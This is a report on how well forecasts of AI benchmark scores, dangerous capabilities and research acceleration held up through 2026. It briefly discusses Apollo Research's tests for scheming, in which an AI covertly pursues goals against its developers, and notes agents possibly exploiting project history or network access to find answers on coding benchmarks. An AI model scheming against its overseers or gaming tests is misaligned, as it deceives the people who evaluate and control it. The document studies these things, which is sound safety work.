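A forecast of "60% on SWE-bench Verified" for this model would have been almost exactly right by one figure and 27 points too high by the other. Forecasters therefore have to state which figure they are predicting, or nobody can score the forecast.

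Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. For SWE-bench Verified, they based the weak-elicitation forecast on 17 models that they ran with their own simple scaffold, and the strong-elicitation forecast on the highest publicly reported scores. For January 2026 they predicted 54% and 87%, respectively. On Cybench they predicted 55% and 66%. The gap was narrower probably because few people had tried to optimize agents for Cybench. On RE-Bench they predicted a score of 0.73, where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a human expert's solution. They made only a weak-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench because METR had put little effort into elicitation and no stronger public results existed.

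### The results in January 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the best scores at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 led SWE-bench Verified with 80.9%, 6 points below the strong-elicitation forecast. The forecast was good, but there was little room for a large error. OpenAI had already announced 71.7% for its o3 model in December 2024, so a forecast of no progress would have missed by only 9 points.

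For weak elicitation, the closest comparison is a SWE-bench leaderboard where every model runs in the same minimal scaffold, with a command line and no special tools. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports a score of 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. The result appeared in February, but the model had been out since November, so it was part of the January frontier. The forecast was 23 points too low, though some of the gap may be because Pimpale and colleagues used a different scaffold.

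On Cybench, Anthropic reported 82% for Claude Opus 4.5, averaged over single attempts. This was 16 points above the strong-elicitation forecast and 27 above the weak one. Anthropic gave the model a terminal, a code editor and standard hacking tools, a setup between the two elicitation conditions. It ran 39 of the 40 tasks, and the missing one could have changed the result by only about 2 points.

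The RE-Bench comparison is the roughest. The best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, from Gemini 3 Pro, 0.40 above the forecast. But Google left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access, and on most of the others it gave the model 16 two-hour attempts and counted the best one. Selecting the best of many attempts is a form of elicitation, so part of the 0.40 gap exists because the forecast assumed weaker elicitation than Google used.

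| Forecast for January 2026 | Predicted | Reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, weak elicitation | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| Cybench, strong elicitation | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| Cybench, weak elicitation | 55% | 82% (no separate weak result) | up to 27 points too low |
| RE-Bench, weak elicitation | 0.73 | 1.13 (5 of 7 tasks, best of 16 attempts) | up to 0.40 too low |

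The two SWE-bench misses and the strong-elicitation miss on Cybench have an RMSE of about 16.5 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. The only forecast that was too high was for a test on which scores were already near the top. The others, including both Cybench forecasts, were too low.

Even so, the method did much better than assuming no progress. The best Cybench score was about 35% at the end of 2024, when forecasters began answering a survey run by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. The method correctly predicted a large rise, though a smaller one than the actual 47 points. The 421 people who answered the survey made similar mistakes, although they shared no formula. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on Cybench. Their median of 1.1 on RE-Bench was almost exactly right, but the survey asked for the best score anyone would reach,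 not for a score with weak elicitation.

The AI 2027 scenario also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Epoch AI found the slowdown slightly puzzling. All the models it had run on the test had together solved 87% of the tasks, so a single model would have had to solve almost as many as all of them combined to score 85%.

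### The forecast dates for higher scores

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach 90% on the first two tests and 1.0 on RE-Bench. They estimated a range of dates by bootstrapping, which meant drawing 10,000 random samples from their data, refitting the curves to each sample and recording the date that each fit gave. The range reflects how much the forecast depends on which few models were in the data, but it doesn't include the chance that progress speeds up.

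| Milestone | Forecast date | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified 90%, strong | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 93.9% in April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified 90%, weak | January 2028 | | 97.0% by September 2026 |
| Cybench 90%, strong | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 100% on 35 of the 40 tasks, by a February 2026 model |
| Cybench 90%, weak | June 2027 | | no separate result |
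| RE-Bench 1.0, weak | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | 1.13 on 5 of the 7 tasks in November 2025 |

The forecast's strong-elicitation date for SWE-bench Verified was almost exactly right. Scores barely changed between November and February. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and 87.6% for Opus 4.7 in April. The jump past 90% came from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model without a general release. It leads the April list in insidejob.pages.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

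The weak-elicitation date was at least 16 months too late. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) showed three models above 96% with a minimal scaffold, led by Claude Opus 5. Scores this high need some caution because Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5–10% of the tasks have errors. Some of the improvement may also come from agents finding answers instead of working them out. Epoch AI deletes each project's later history before a run so that a model can't look up the human fix. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* discusses models exploiting network access and project history, and notes that minimal scaffolds give an agent unrestricted use of the command line. Found answers are unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since several companies' models had passed 75% with minimal scaffolds by February.

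The forecast's most serious miss was on Cybench. *Cybench*, a web page of Anthropic's results on the test, lists a score of 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model dates from February 2026, ten months before the central forecast date and two months before the start of the 95% interval. However, Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 tasks. If Opus 4.6 had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5% on the full test, just short of the milestone.

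The choice of tasks can substantially change a model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% on 39 tasks and 89% on the later set of 35. If the smaller set came from the larger one and nothing else changed, the model succeeded in only about a fifth of its attempts on the four tasks that Anthropic dropped. The choice has mattered less on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Epoch AI uses 484, but Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the 16 tasks it omits would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

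For RE-Bench, the 95% interval covers almost eight years. Gemini 3 Pro's result falls inside it, as nearly any result would, and the interval is too wide for a company to plan safeguards around. Google has published little since then. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reports that Google described gains over Gemini 3 Pro in machine-learning research without giving details, and found the newer model too inconsistent.

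### The shrinking gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds

The two SWE-bench forecasts for January 2026 were 33 points apart, but the results were only 4 apart. Elaborate scaffolds had helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet a great deal, and the forecasts assumed they would help later models about as much. By early 2026, the best models needed them far less. In Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 77.8% and 79.0% with each of three scaffolds, one of them minimal.

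The likely reason is that companies had begun to train models directly on long tasks with tools. A model that has learned to search a code base, run the tests and correct its own mistakes doesn't need outside software (a scaffold) to guide it through those steps. The weak-elicitation forecast didn't account for this change in training.

The gap hasn't closed for every model or test. In the same comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.4% with the minimal scaffold and 76.0% with the best one. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, the Center for AI Safety found that OpenAI's models scored higher with OpenAI's Codex software than with a plain command line, by amounts ranging from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. Epoch AI also reported significantly higher scores after it upgraded its scaffold, test environment and token limits in February 2026. A forecaster can't assume the gap will be zero on the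 next test, particularly a new one nobody has trained for.

### Leaving out inference-time computation

Pimpale and colleagues warned that they hadn't accounted for inference-time computation, the computation a model uses while working on a task. They fitted almost all their forecasts to models that predate training to reason at length. The one exception in their data was a scaffold that used OpenAI's o1. They expected newer training, including reinforcement learning on agent tasks, to help models make better use of extra computation. Some of them thought even the strong-elicitation forecasts were too low.

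The paper was right about the direction for Cybench, RE-Bench and the weak-elicitation forecast on SWE-bench Verified. The caveat also makes its weak-elicitation forecasts harder to judge, because they were for an agent that nobody had optimized and that used no additional inference-time computation. SWE-bench's February run used Claude Opus 4.5 in a high-reasoning setting, and Vals AI's test of Claude Opus 5 used about 1.09 million tokens and almost ten minutes per task. Both runs had a simple scaffold but used considerable computation, so strictly speaking they don't meet the conditions of the forecast.

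That is a fair defense of the statistical method, but it would be little help to a company that had used the forecast to decide when to prepare safeguards, because attackers can use reasoning models too.

Longer reasoning isn't the whole explanation either. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified with extended thinking and 80.9% without it. This suggests that training contributed more than the extra thinking did, although an agent still does a lot of computing over a long series of steps without extended thinking.

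An agent's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on Cybench with one attempt per task than the older Opus 4.1 did with several. An attacker can often try again after a failure, so a forecast of the single-attempt score may understate the danger. A complete forecast for an agent test would specify the scaffold, the tasks, the number of attempts and the limit on tokens or time.

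### From these scores to a danger threshold

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21 of Anthropic's 45 hard tasks, or 47%, just below the company's 50% checkpoint. A forecaster who knew the overall score in advance couldn't have told which side of the checkpoint the model would land on, so the company would have to forecast the hard tasks separately, with less than a tenth as many data points per model.

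On RE-Bench, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, above the 1.0 that Pimpale and colleagues treated as matching an expert. Google still judged the model's performance "substantially below the alert threshold". Its threshold concerns a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, and RE-Bench's few well-defined tasks with clear scores are only a small part of that work.

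Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks at the time. It treated attacks on simulated networks as its main sign of catastrophic risk and used Cybench for general coverage. An early warning about Cybench would have shown that hacking skills were improving faster than expected, but not whether a model was too dangerous to release.

### The field's frontier and one company's model

A forecast by date describes the best agent anyone will have, which isn't necessarily the model a particular company is about to train. That may be the right thing for a government or outside researchers to predict. But a company's leadership has to decide about one training run, and the date formula gives every company the same forecast.

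In November 2025, Anthropic's comparison on SWE-bench Verified put Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, GPT-5.1 at 76.3% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2%. The strong-elicitation forecast of 87% for January was therefore 6 points too high for Anthropic but almost 11 too high for Google. These companies were close together, and a company a year behind them would get a much less accurate forecast unless it subtracted its usual lag.

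Progress at a single company is also less even than the trend, so a company can't use a smooth curve to predict a jump in its next model's score. On Cybench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60% in Anthropic's tests, and Opus 4.5, released about two months later, scored 82%. In October 2025, the forecast of 66% for January would have looked about right based on Anthropic's results alone, but Opus 4.5 then scored 16 points higher than the forecast.

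The date formula also leaves out the decisions a company controls. It gives the same forecast for a run of 10^25 FLOP and a run of 10^26 FLOP if the models come out on the same day, so it can't help leadership choose between them. If the company finishes a model and holds it back for six months, the forecast score rises although the model hasn't changed. The dates in the data are public release dates, and a leading company may have the same abilities in-house months earlier. By the time the public trend reaches a danger level, the company's staff may already be using a model that has passed it.

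## Forecasts of dangerous capabilities themselves: precursor tests and expert panels

A statistical forecast of Cybench or RE-Bench results gives a test score, and someone still has to judge how dangerous a model with that score would be. Some researchers forecast the dangerous capability more directly, either by testing models for a simpler skill that should appear first or by asking experts when the capability will arrive.

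### Apollo Research's precursor tests

A precursor test measures a skill that seems necessary for a dangerous one. If models have to learn the simpler skill first, a company can treat a high precursor score as a warning and prepare before the dangerous skill appears. AI companies' safety policies often rely on such tests, according to Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), which checked whether one set of these tests would have worked.

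Apollo studied the dangerous capability of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024 Apollo built precursor tests for two skills, reasoning about oneself and tracking what someone else knows. In December 2024 it released tests of scheming itself. Every test had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones. Apollo later ran all the tests on 22 models, 100 times per model, and compared the success rates.

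Precursor scores predicted scheming scores poorly. Apollo fitted a straight line to predict scheming scores from precursor scores and got low values of R-squared, the share of the variation between models that the line explains. It also tried 100 pairs of alarm levels for each difficulty, looking for a precursor score that every model would reach before its scheming score became worrying. Some pairs missed few models, but often for an almost trivial reason, such as a scheming level set as high as 0.85. Across its analyses, Apollo rated the predictive power as low to medium and "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes decisions. The easy versions were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were useless or misleading.

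The design of the hard precursor tasks was part of the problem. They often depended on one unexpected insight, and even very capable models scored zero if they missed it. Tasks like these can fail to give warning while the dangerous skill develops.

The two sets of tests also measured rather different things. Precursor scores had a correlation of 0.82 with a general index of model capability, while scheming scores had a correlation of 0.41, which wasn't statistically significant. General capability therefore accounts for about 67% of the variation in precursor scores and 17% of the variation in scheming scores. One likely reason is that a scheming score depends partly on whether the model is inclined to scheme, as well as on whether it can. Apollo's result may therefore be too pessimistic for cyberattack or biology tests, where evaluators can tell the model to attempt the task.

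In another way the result is too optimistic. The same 22 models took both sets of tests, and Apollo could look for the best predictors already knowing the results. A company that hasn't trained its model yet would first have to forecast the precursor score, then rely on the weak relationship between that score and the dangerous skill.

### When a direct test is impossible

Apollo advises evaluators to measure the capability of interest directly wherever they can, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. A company can still build the direct test early, run it on its current models and extrapolate the scores, though it then faces the problem of weak models that all score zero.

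*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that ethics or cost may rule out running a dangerous task from start to finish, even once a model is trained. Evaluators instead use proxy tasks and set the pass mark with a safety buffer, so that models should reach it some months, or some multiple of effective compute, before they reach the dangerous level. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, a fourfold buffer in effective compute lasts about nine months even if the company never uses more hardware. DeepMind also prefers tests that record gradual progress, for example by giving credit for milestones within a long task. Milestones would have helped with Apollo's hard tasks, where a model that lacked the necessary insight got no credit.

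A newer approach looks for the precursor inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) monitors both a mechanism that a particular ability builds on and gradual changes in the model's behavior, because either signal alone can give false alarms. In its experiments, the ability appeared at 1.11 to 1.36 times the training step of the combined signal. After a signal at step 10,000, for example, the ability should appear between steps 11,100 and 13,600.

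This warning is much more precise than Apollo's tests could give, but it comes about 84% of the way through the steps leading up to the ability. A company also has to calibrate the interval on repeated training runs of the same kind, which are too expensive at the size of its largest model. The paper's standards for early warnings are more widely useful. Under them, researchers should report how far ahead a signal comes as well as how well it correlates, and should test it on runs set up so that the ability never appears, where a rise in the precursor would be a false alarm.

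### The virology forecast

Expert panels don't need a precursor, since panelists can consider anything they know about models, attackers and laboratories. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind commissioned professional forecasters for *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) to predict when models would reach given scores on the company's own tests. Such forecasts are easier to score than forecasts about "dangerous AI" in general, provided the company keeps running the same tests.

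The most striking miss so far comes from a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Participants were asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and their median answer was after 2030. But by April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 could match a group of top virologists. It scored 43.8% on the whole test and did better than 94% of the individual experts on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

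The forecast was therefore more than five years too late. A company that had timed its biology safeguards to the median date would have had no warning. The panel expected most of the other capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute thinks models had probably already reached one of those too, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

Scores on the virology test seem to have risen more slowly since then. In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* gave a score of 52% for Beam, tied for third among 13 models. If progress has slowed, the panel's main mistake was about how close models already were, and up-to-date test results might have helped more than a better theory of AI progress. Strong results are also no longer confined to one company. On a related test about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected, all 13 models scored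 at least 48%, compared with 31% for human experts.

The panel had also estimated how passing the virology test would change the risk. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. By those figures, o3's result should have multiplied the experts' estimate by five. But when the institute surveyed a different panel some months after that result, the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Because the panels had different members, this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update. It does suggest that a company shouldn't expect experts to report a higher risk just because models have passed a test that experts once considered alarming.

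### A laboratory trial with the opposite error

The second panel's main task was to predict the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from summer 2025, including some with their biology safeguards removed. The main result was the share of novices who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus.

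In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare this result with forecasts from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction).

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
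| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people expected language models to help a lot, but the trial found no significant difference between the groups. Its percentages correspond to about five successful novices in the first group and four in the second, so chance could have changed them considerably. The 95% confidence interval for the second group runs from about 1% to 13%. The median forecast of 27% is far above this range, and the superforecasters' 16% is slightly above it.

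One panel underestimated how well models would do on a written virology test, and another overestimated how much models of about the same generation would help people at a laboratory bench. Thresholds usually concern help at the bench, so even a perfect forecast of the test scores could have misled a company about what a novice would achieve with the model.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks even more than other participants in a 2022 tournament, so the trial alone doesn't show that companies should ask superforecasters instead of virologists. Superforecasters may simply tend to predict smaller changes, which makes them more accurate when a new technology disappoints but less accurate otherwise.

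Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's result and answered again. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial was a 7% success rate with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. They had typically expected 27% from 2025 models, so this was a large revision, and perhaps too large. With groups of the same size, 7% would mean only one or two more successful novices than in the original trial. They revised their estimates of outbreak risk much less; 26 people lowered theirs, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

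### Forecasting a company's own risk levels

The AI Digest survey for 2025 asked about benchmark scores and also whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in four areas. Of all panel questions so far, the one about risk levels comes closest to what a company's leadership needs to know, because a risk level determines which safeguards the company has promised. Epoch AI lists the median probabilities and the outcomes.

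| Change in OpenAI's risk level by the end of 2025 | Median probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

For the first three questions, the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. Three questions are too few to judge a panel, particularly as one general jump in model ability could have decided all of them. Still, respondents considered the most dangerous of these changes the least likely.

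Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts doubted that models would help an expert invent a truly new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition of high risk also included giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated this route to a high rating. Some also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting an increase. A forecast of an official risk level is partly a forecast of the company's behavior, and the company can change the categories mid-year, as happened with the persuasion question.

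Respondents made a similar mistake on Cybench, where their median forecast was 20 points too low. Some stressed how hard the tasks were without extrapolating the trend in scores, and many thought companies would not disclose strong hacking results.

Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that two members of the project, which is known for expecting very fast progress, did worst on RE-Bench because their forecasts were too high.

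### Panels in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. In late 2025 it asked the panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, as an indicator of whether AI could speed up AI research. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December.

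This apparent five-year error, which emerged within weeks, rests on a tiny set of problems. A reader pointed out in a comment below the report that the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. Each additional problem solved adds almost 7 percentage points to the score, so a forecaster could be right about the pace of progress and still miss by a wide margin.

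A survey question from spring 2026 gives better evidence. It concerned METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. On 20 April the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

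Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is close to the long-run trend. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The experts' median was therefore about what extrapolating the old trend would have given, but the trend had sped up. The researcher's January 2026 forecasts already seemed "much too conservative" a month later.

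Todd (2026), a member of the panel, describes making this mistake in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had seen signs of faster progress since 2024 but didn't know whether it would last, so the forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also mistakenly thought in percentage points. Low on an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain may signal large ones to come. After correcting both habits, Todd predicted a time horizon of 6 hours for the end of 2026, a prediction that still looked plausible in October.

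For cyberattacks, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* predicted the cybercrime losses that people will report to the FBI in 2026, not the results of a test of models. The median expert expects $25 billion if AI progresses slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. The actual total will be weak evidence of whether a particular model can break into a hardened network, because losses also depend on fraud, defenses and how many victims come forward. In biology, there is no result to compare with the 7% forecast for a 2026 laboratory trial. The AI Digest repeated its survey in January 2026, and its questions run to the end of the year.

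The 2026 panels haven't shown that they forecast better than the earlier ones. On AI research ability, where results have come in, the typical expert again predicted slower progress than occurred.

### Correcting the errors

If a panel usually expects capabilities to arrive later than they do, a company could try to correct for this by shifting the panel's forecasts earlier. Almost any such shift would have improved the forecasts for the virology test, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons, but it would have worsened the forecast for the laboratory trial, where 27% was already five times too high. A company would therefore need separate track records for written tests, agent tasks and experiments with people, and it has only one scored experiment with people so far.

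Frequent surveys are a simpler remedy. The longest known time horizon doubled during the three weeks the spring 2026 panel took to answer. If the company surveyed its experts again whenever a new result came out, they would at least start from the current figure.

Newer data wouldn't fix Apollo's precursor tests in the same way. Apollo measured the precursor skill and scheming on the same models, so none of its error came from outdated information. The precursor carried too little information about scheming. Evaluators can discover this quickly by running both tests on existing models before anyone relies on the precursor as a warning, whereas a panel's forecast for 2030 can take years to score.

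## Claude Mythos Preview and forecasts from a capability index

By mid-2026 the best models had little room left to improve on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks, old and new, into one number per model. The number has no upper limit, so a forecaster can plot it against release dates for years and extend the trend line.

### How an index puts different tests on one scale

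The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI calculates it with item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the basic formula:

score = sigmoid(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

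Suppose a is 0.2 for two benchmarks, and one model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. Its ability is then 5 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 5 points below the second's, so the second benchmark is 10 points harder. If another model scores 50% on the first benchmark and a third model scores 50% on the second, the third model is 10 points more able than the other, even though they have no test in common. A real fit estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, from a table of scores with many gaps.

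Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few tests link Anthropic's internal results to other companies' models, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

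An index is least precise for the strongest model, the one a company most wants to measure. If the slope a is 0.2, a model 15 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 95%, and a model 20 points above it scores 98%. A few faulty questions could hide that difference. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level in difficulty, so the model's AECI score had wide error bars.

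### Five months ahead of the line

Through Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the AECI scores of Anthropic's best models had risen in a nearly straight line. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the slope at about 13.6 points a year, based on eight models. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, which is about five months of progress at that rate.

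In the earlier card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the same jump differently, by splitting the trend at one of three earlier models and dividing the slope after the split by the slope before it. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the split point. The highest figure comes from splitting at Opus 4.6, which leaves only two models, released two months apart, to determine the new slope. The two cards also use slightly different scales. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, reports that Anthropic first anchored the AECI to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later corrected the error.

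Anthropic published no AECI forecast before the Mythos run, so this is only a backtest. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line in February, the trend implied a gain of about 2.3 points by 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The actual gain was about 8 points, a level the trend line would not have reached until September 2026. Leaders relying on the trend would have expected the next model to be modestly better than Opus 4.6, and a safeguard scheduled for September would have been five months late. A forecast made before pretraining would also have had to extrapolate further ahead, from fewer models.

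Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced and scored about 4.5 points lower, although a trend line based on release dates would forecast almost the same score for both. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes the gap to Mythos Preview's larger size. If that's right, Anthropic knew the crucial fact before training, because it chose the model's size. It could have corrected the forecast for the larger run, but it would have needed data from past jumps in size to estimate the correction.

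Anthropic ran a check that other users of an index could copy. It refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the scores available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it appeared. Refitting matters because adding new benchmarks can change old models' index scores, so a trend that looks straight today may have looked less straight at the time.

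### The change of slope in 2024

A forecaster using the public index would have made a larger error two years earlier. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning trains these models to work through a problem at length before answering.

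The table extends both ECI lines from a model near the start of each period and compares them with the two AECI cases. The last column converts each forecast error into the time the line takes to rise by that amount.

| Model | Line | Points above the line | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 ECI points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.2 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 14 ECI points a year from o1-mini | 1.5 | 1 |
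| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 13.6 AECI points a year | 5.8 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 13.6 AECI points a year | 1.0 | 1 |

The Fable 5 row makes the forecasting method look better than it is, because Epoch AI fitted that slope partly to the models of 2025 and 2026. Still, a straight line works well while the training method stays the same, though it can be two years behind when the training method changes.

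It's also hard to say when the slope changed. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, before any reasoning model was available, and put the speed-up at 90%. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available at each past date and scored their forecasts for the following six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. But on any single measure, several curves that bend upwards did about as well, and their forecasts differ more the further ahead they reach.

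The acceleration may not extend to every ability. It appeared in the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, all of which lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning. It did not appear in WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. A company that applies the ECI's slope to a biology test is assuming that models' progress in biology accelerated too.

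### Faster research or late reinforcement learning?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that the slope of the AECI had changed, and that Mythos Preview was not a single jump after which the old slope resumed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A company that had kept extending the old line would have been about eleven months behind after one year. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

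METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the cause.

The cause matters beyond the next forecast because one of Anthropic's thresholds depends on it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model meets the threshold when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible reason for the speedup. For this danger, the slope of a capability index is nearly the test itself, but measuring a slope takes several models, so the evidence comes late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic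 that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

In April Anthropic argued that AI was not behind the change. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, and they credited human research. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40-fold. Cotra calculates that a speed-up in labor of about 10 times would be enough. In her calculation, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, since compute contributes too. She squares that number because researchers also need compute to test their ideas, which gives 4 to 9 times, and then raises the result to about 10 because good ideas get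 harder to find. Anthropic's staff now report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is enough by Cotra's calculation but far below the 40-fold Anthropic calculated in April.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). The industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once. If two separate causes had acted on the whole industry, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original speed, and it isn't. So Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which appeared at OpenAI a year earlier.

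METR's lower ratio for all developers fits this account. So do the outside estimates reported in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which convert AECI scores to the public ECI and put Mythos Preview roughly on the industry's trend. But late reinforcement learning can't easily explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen faster since early 2026. Each explanation may hold for part of the period, since METR itself doubts that AI drove the change in late 2025.

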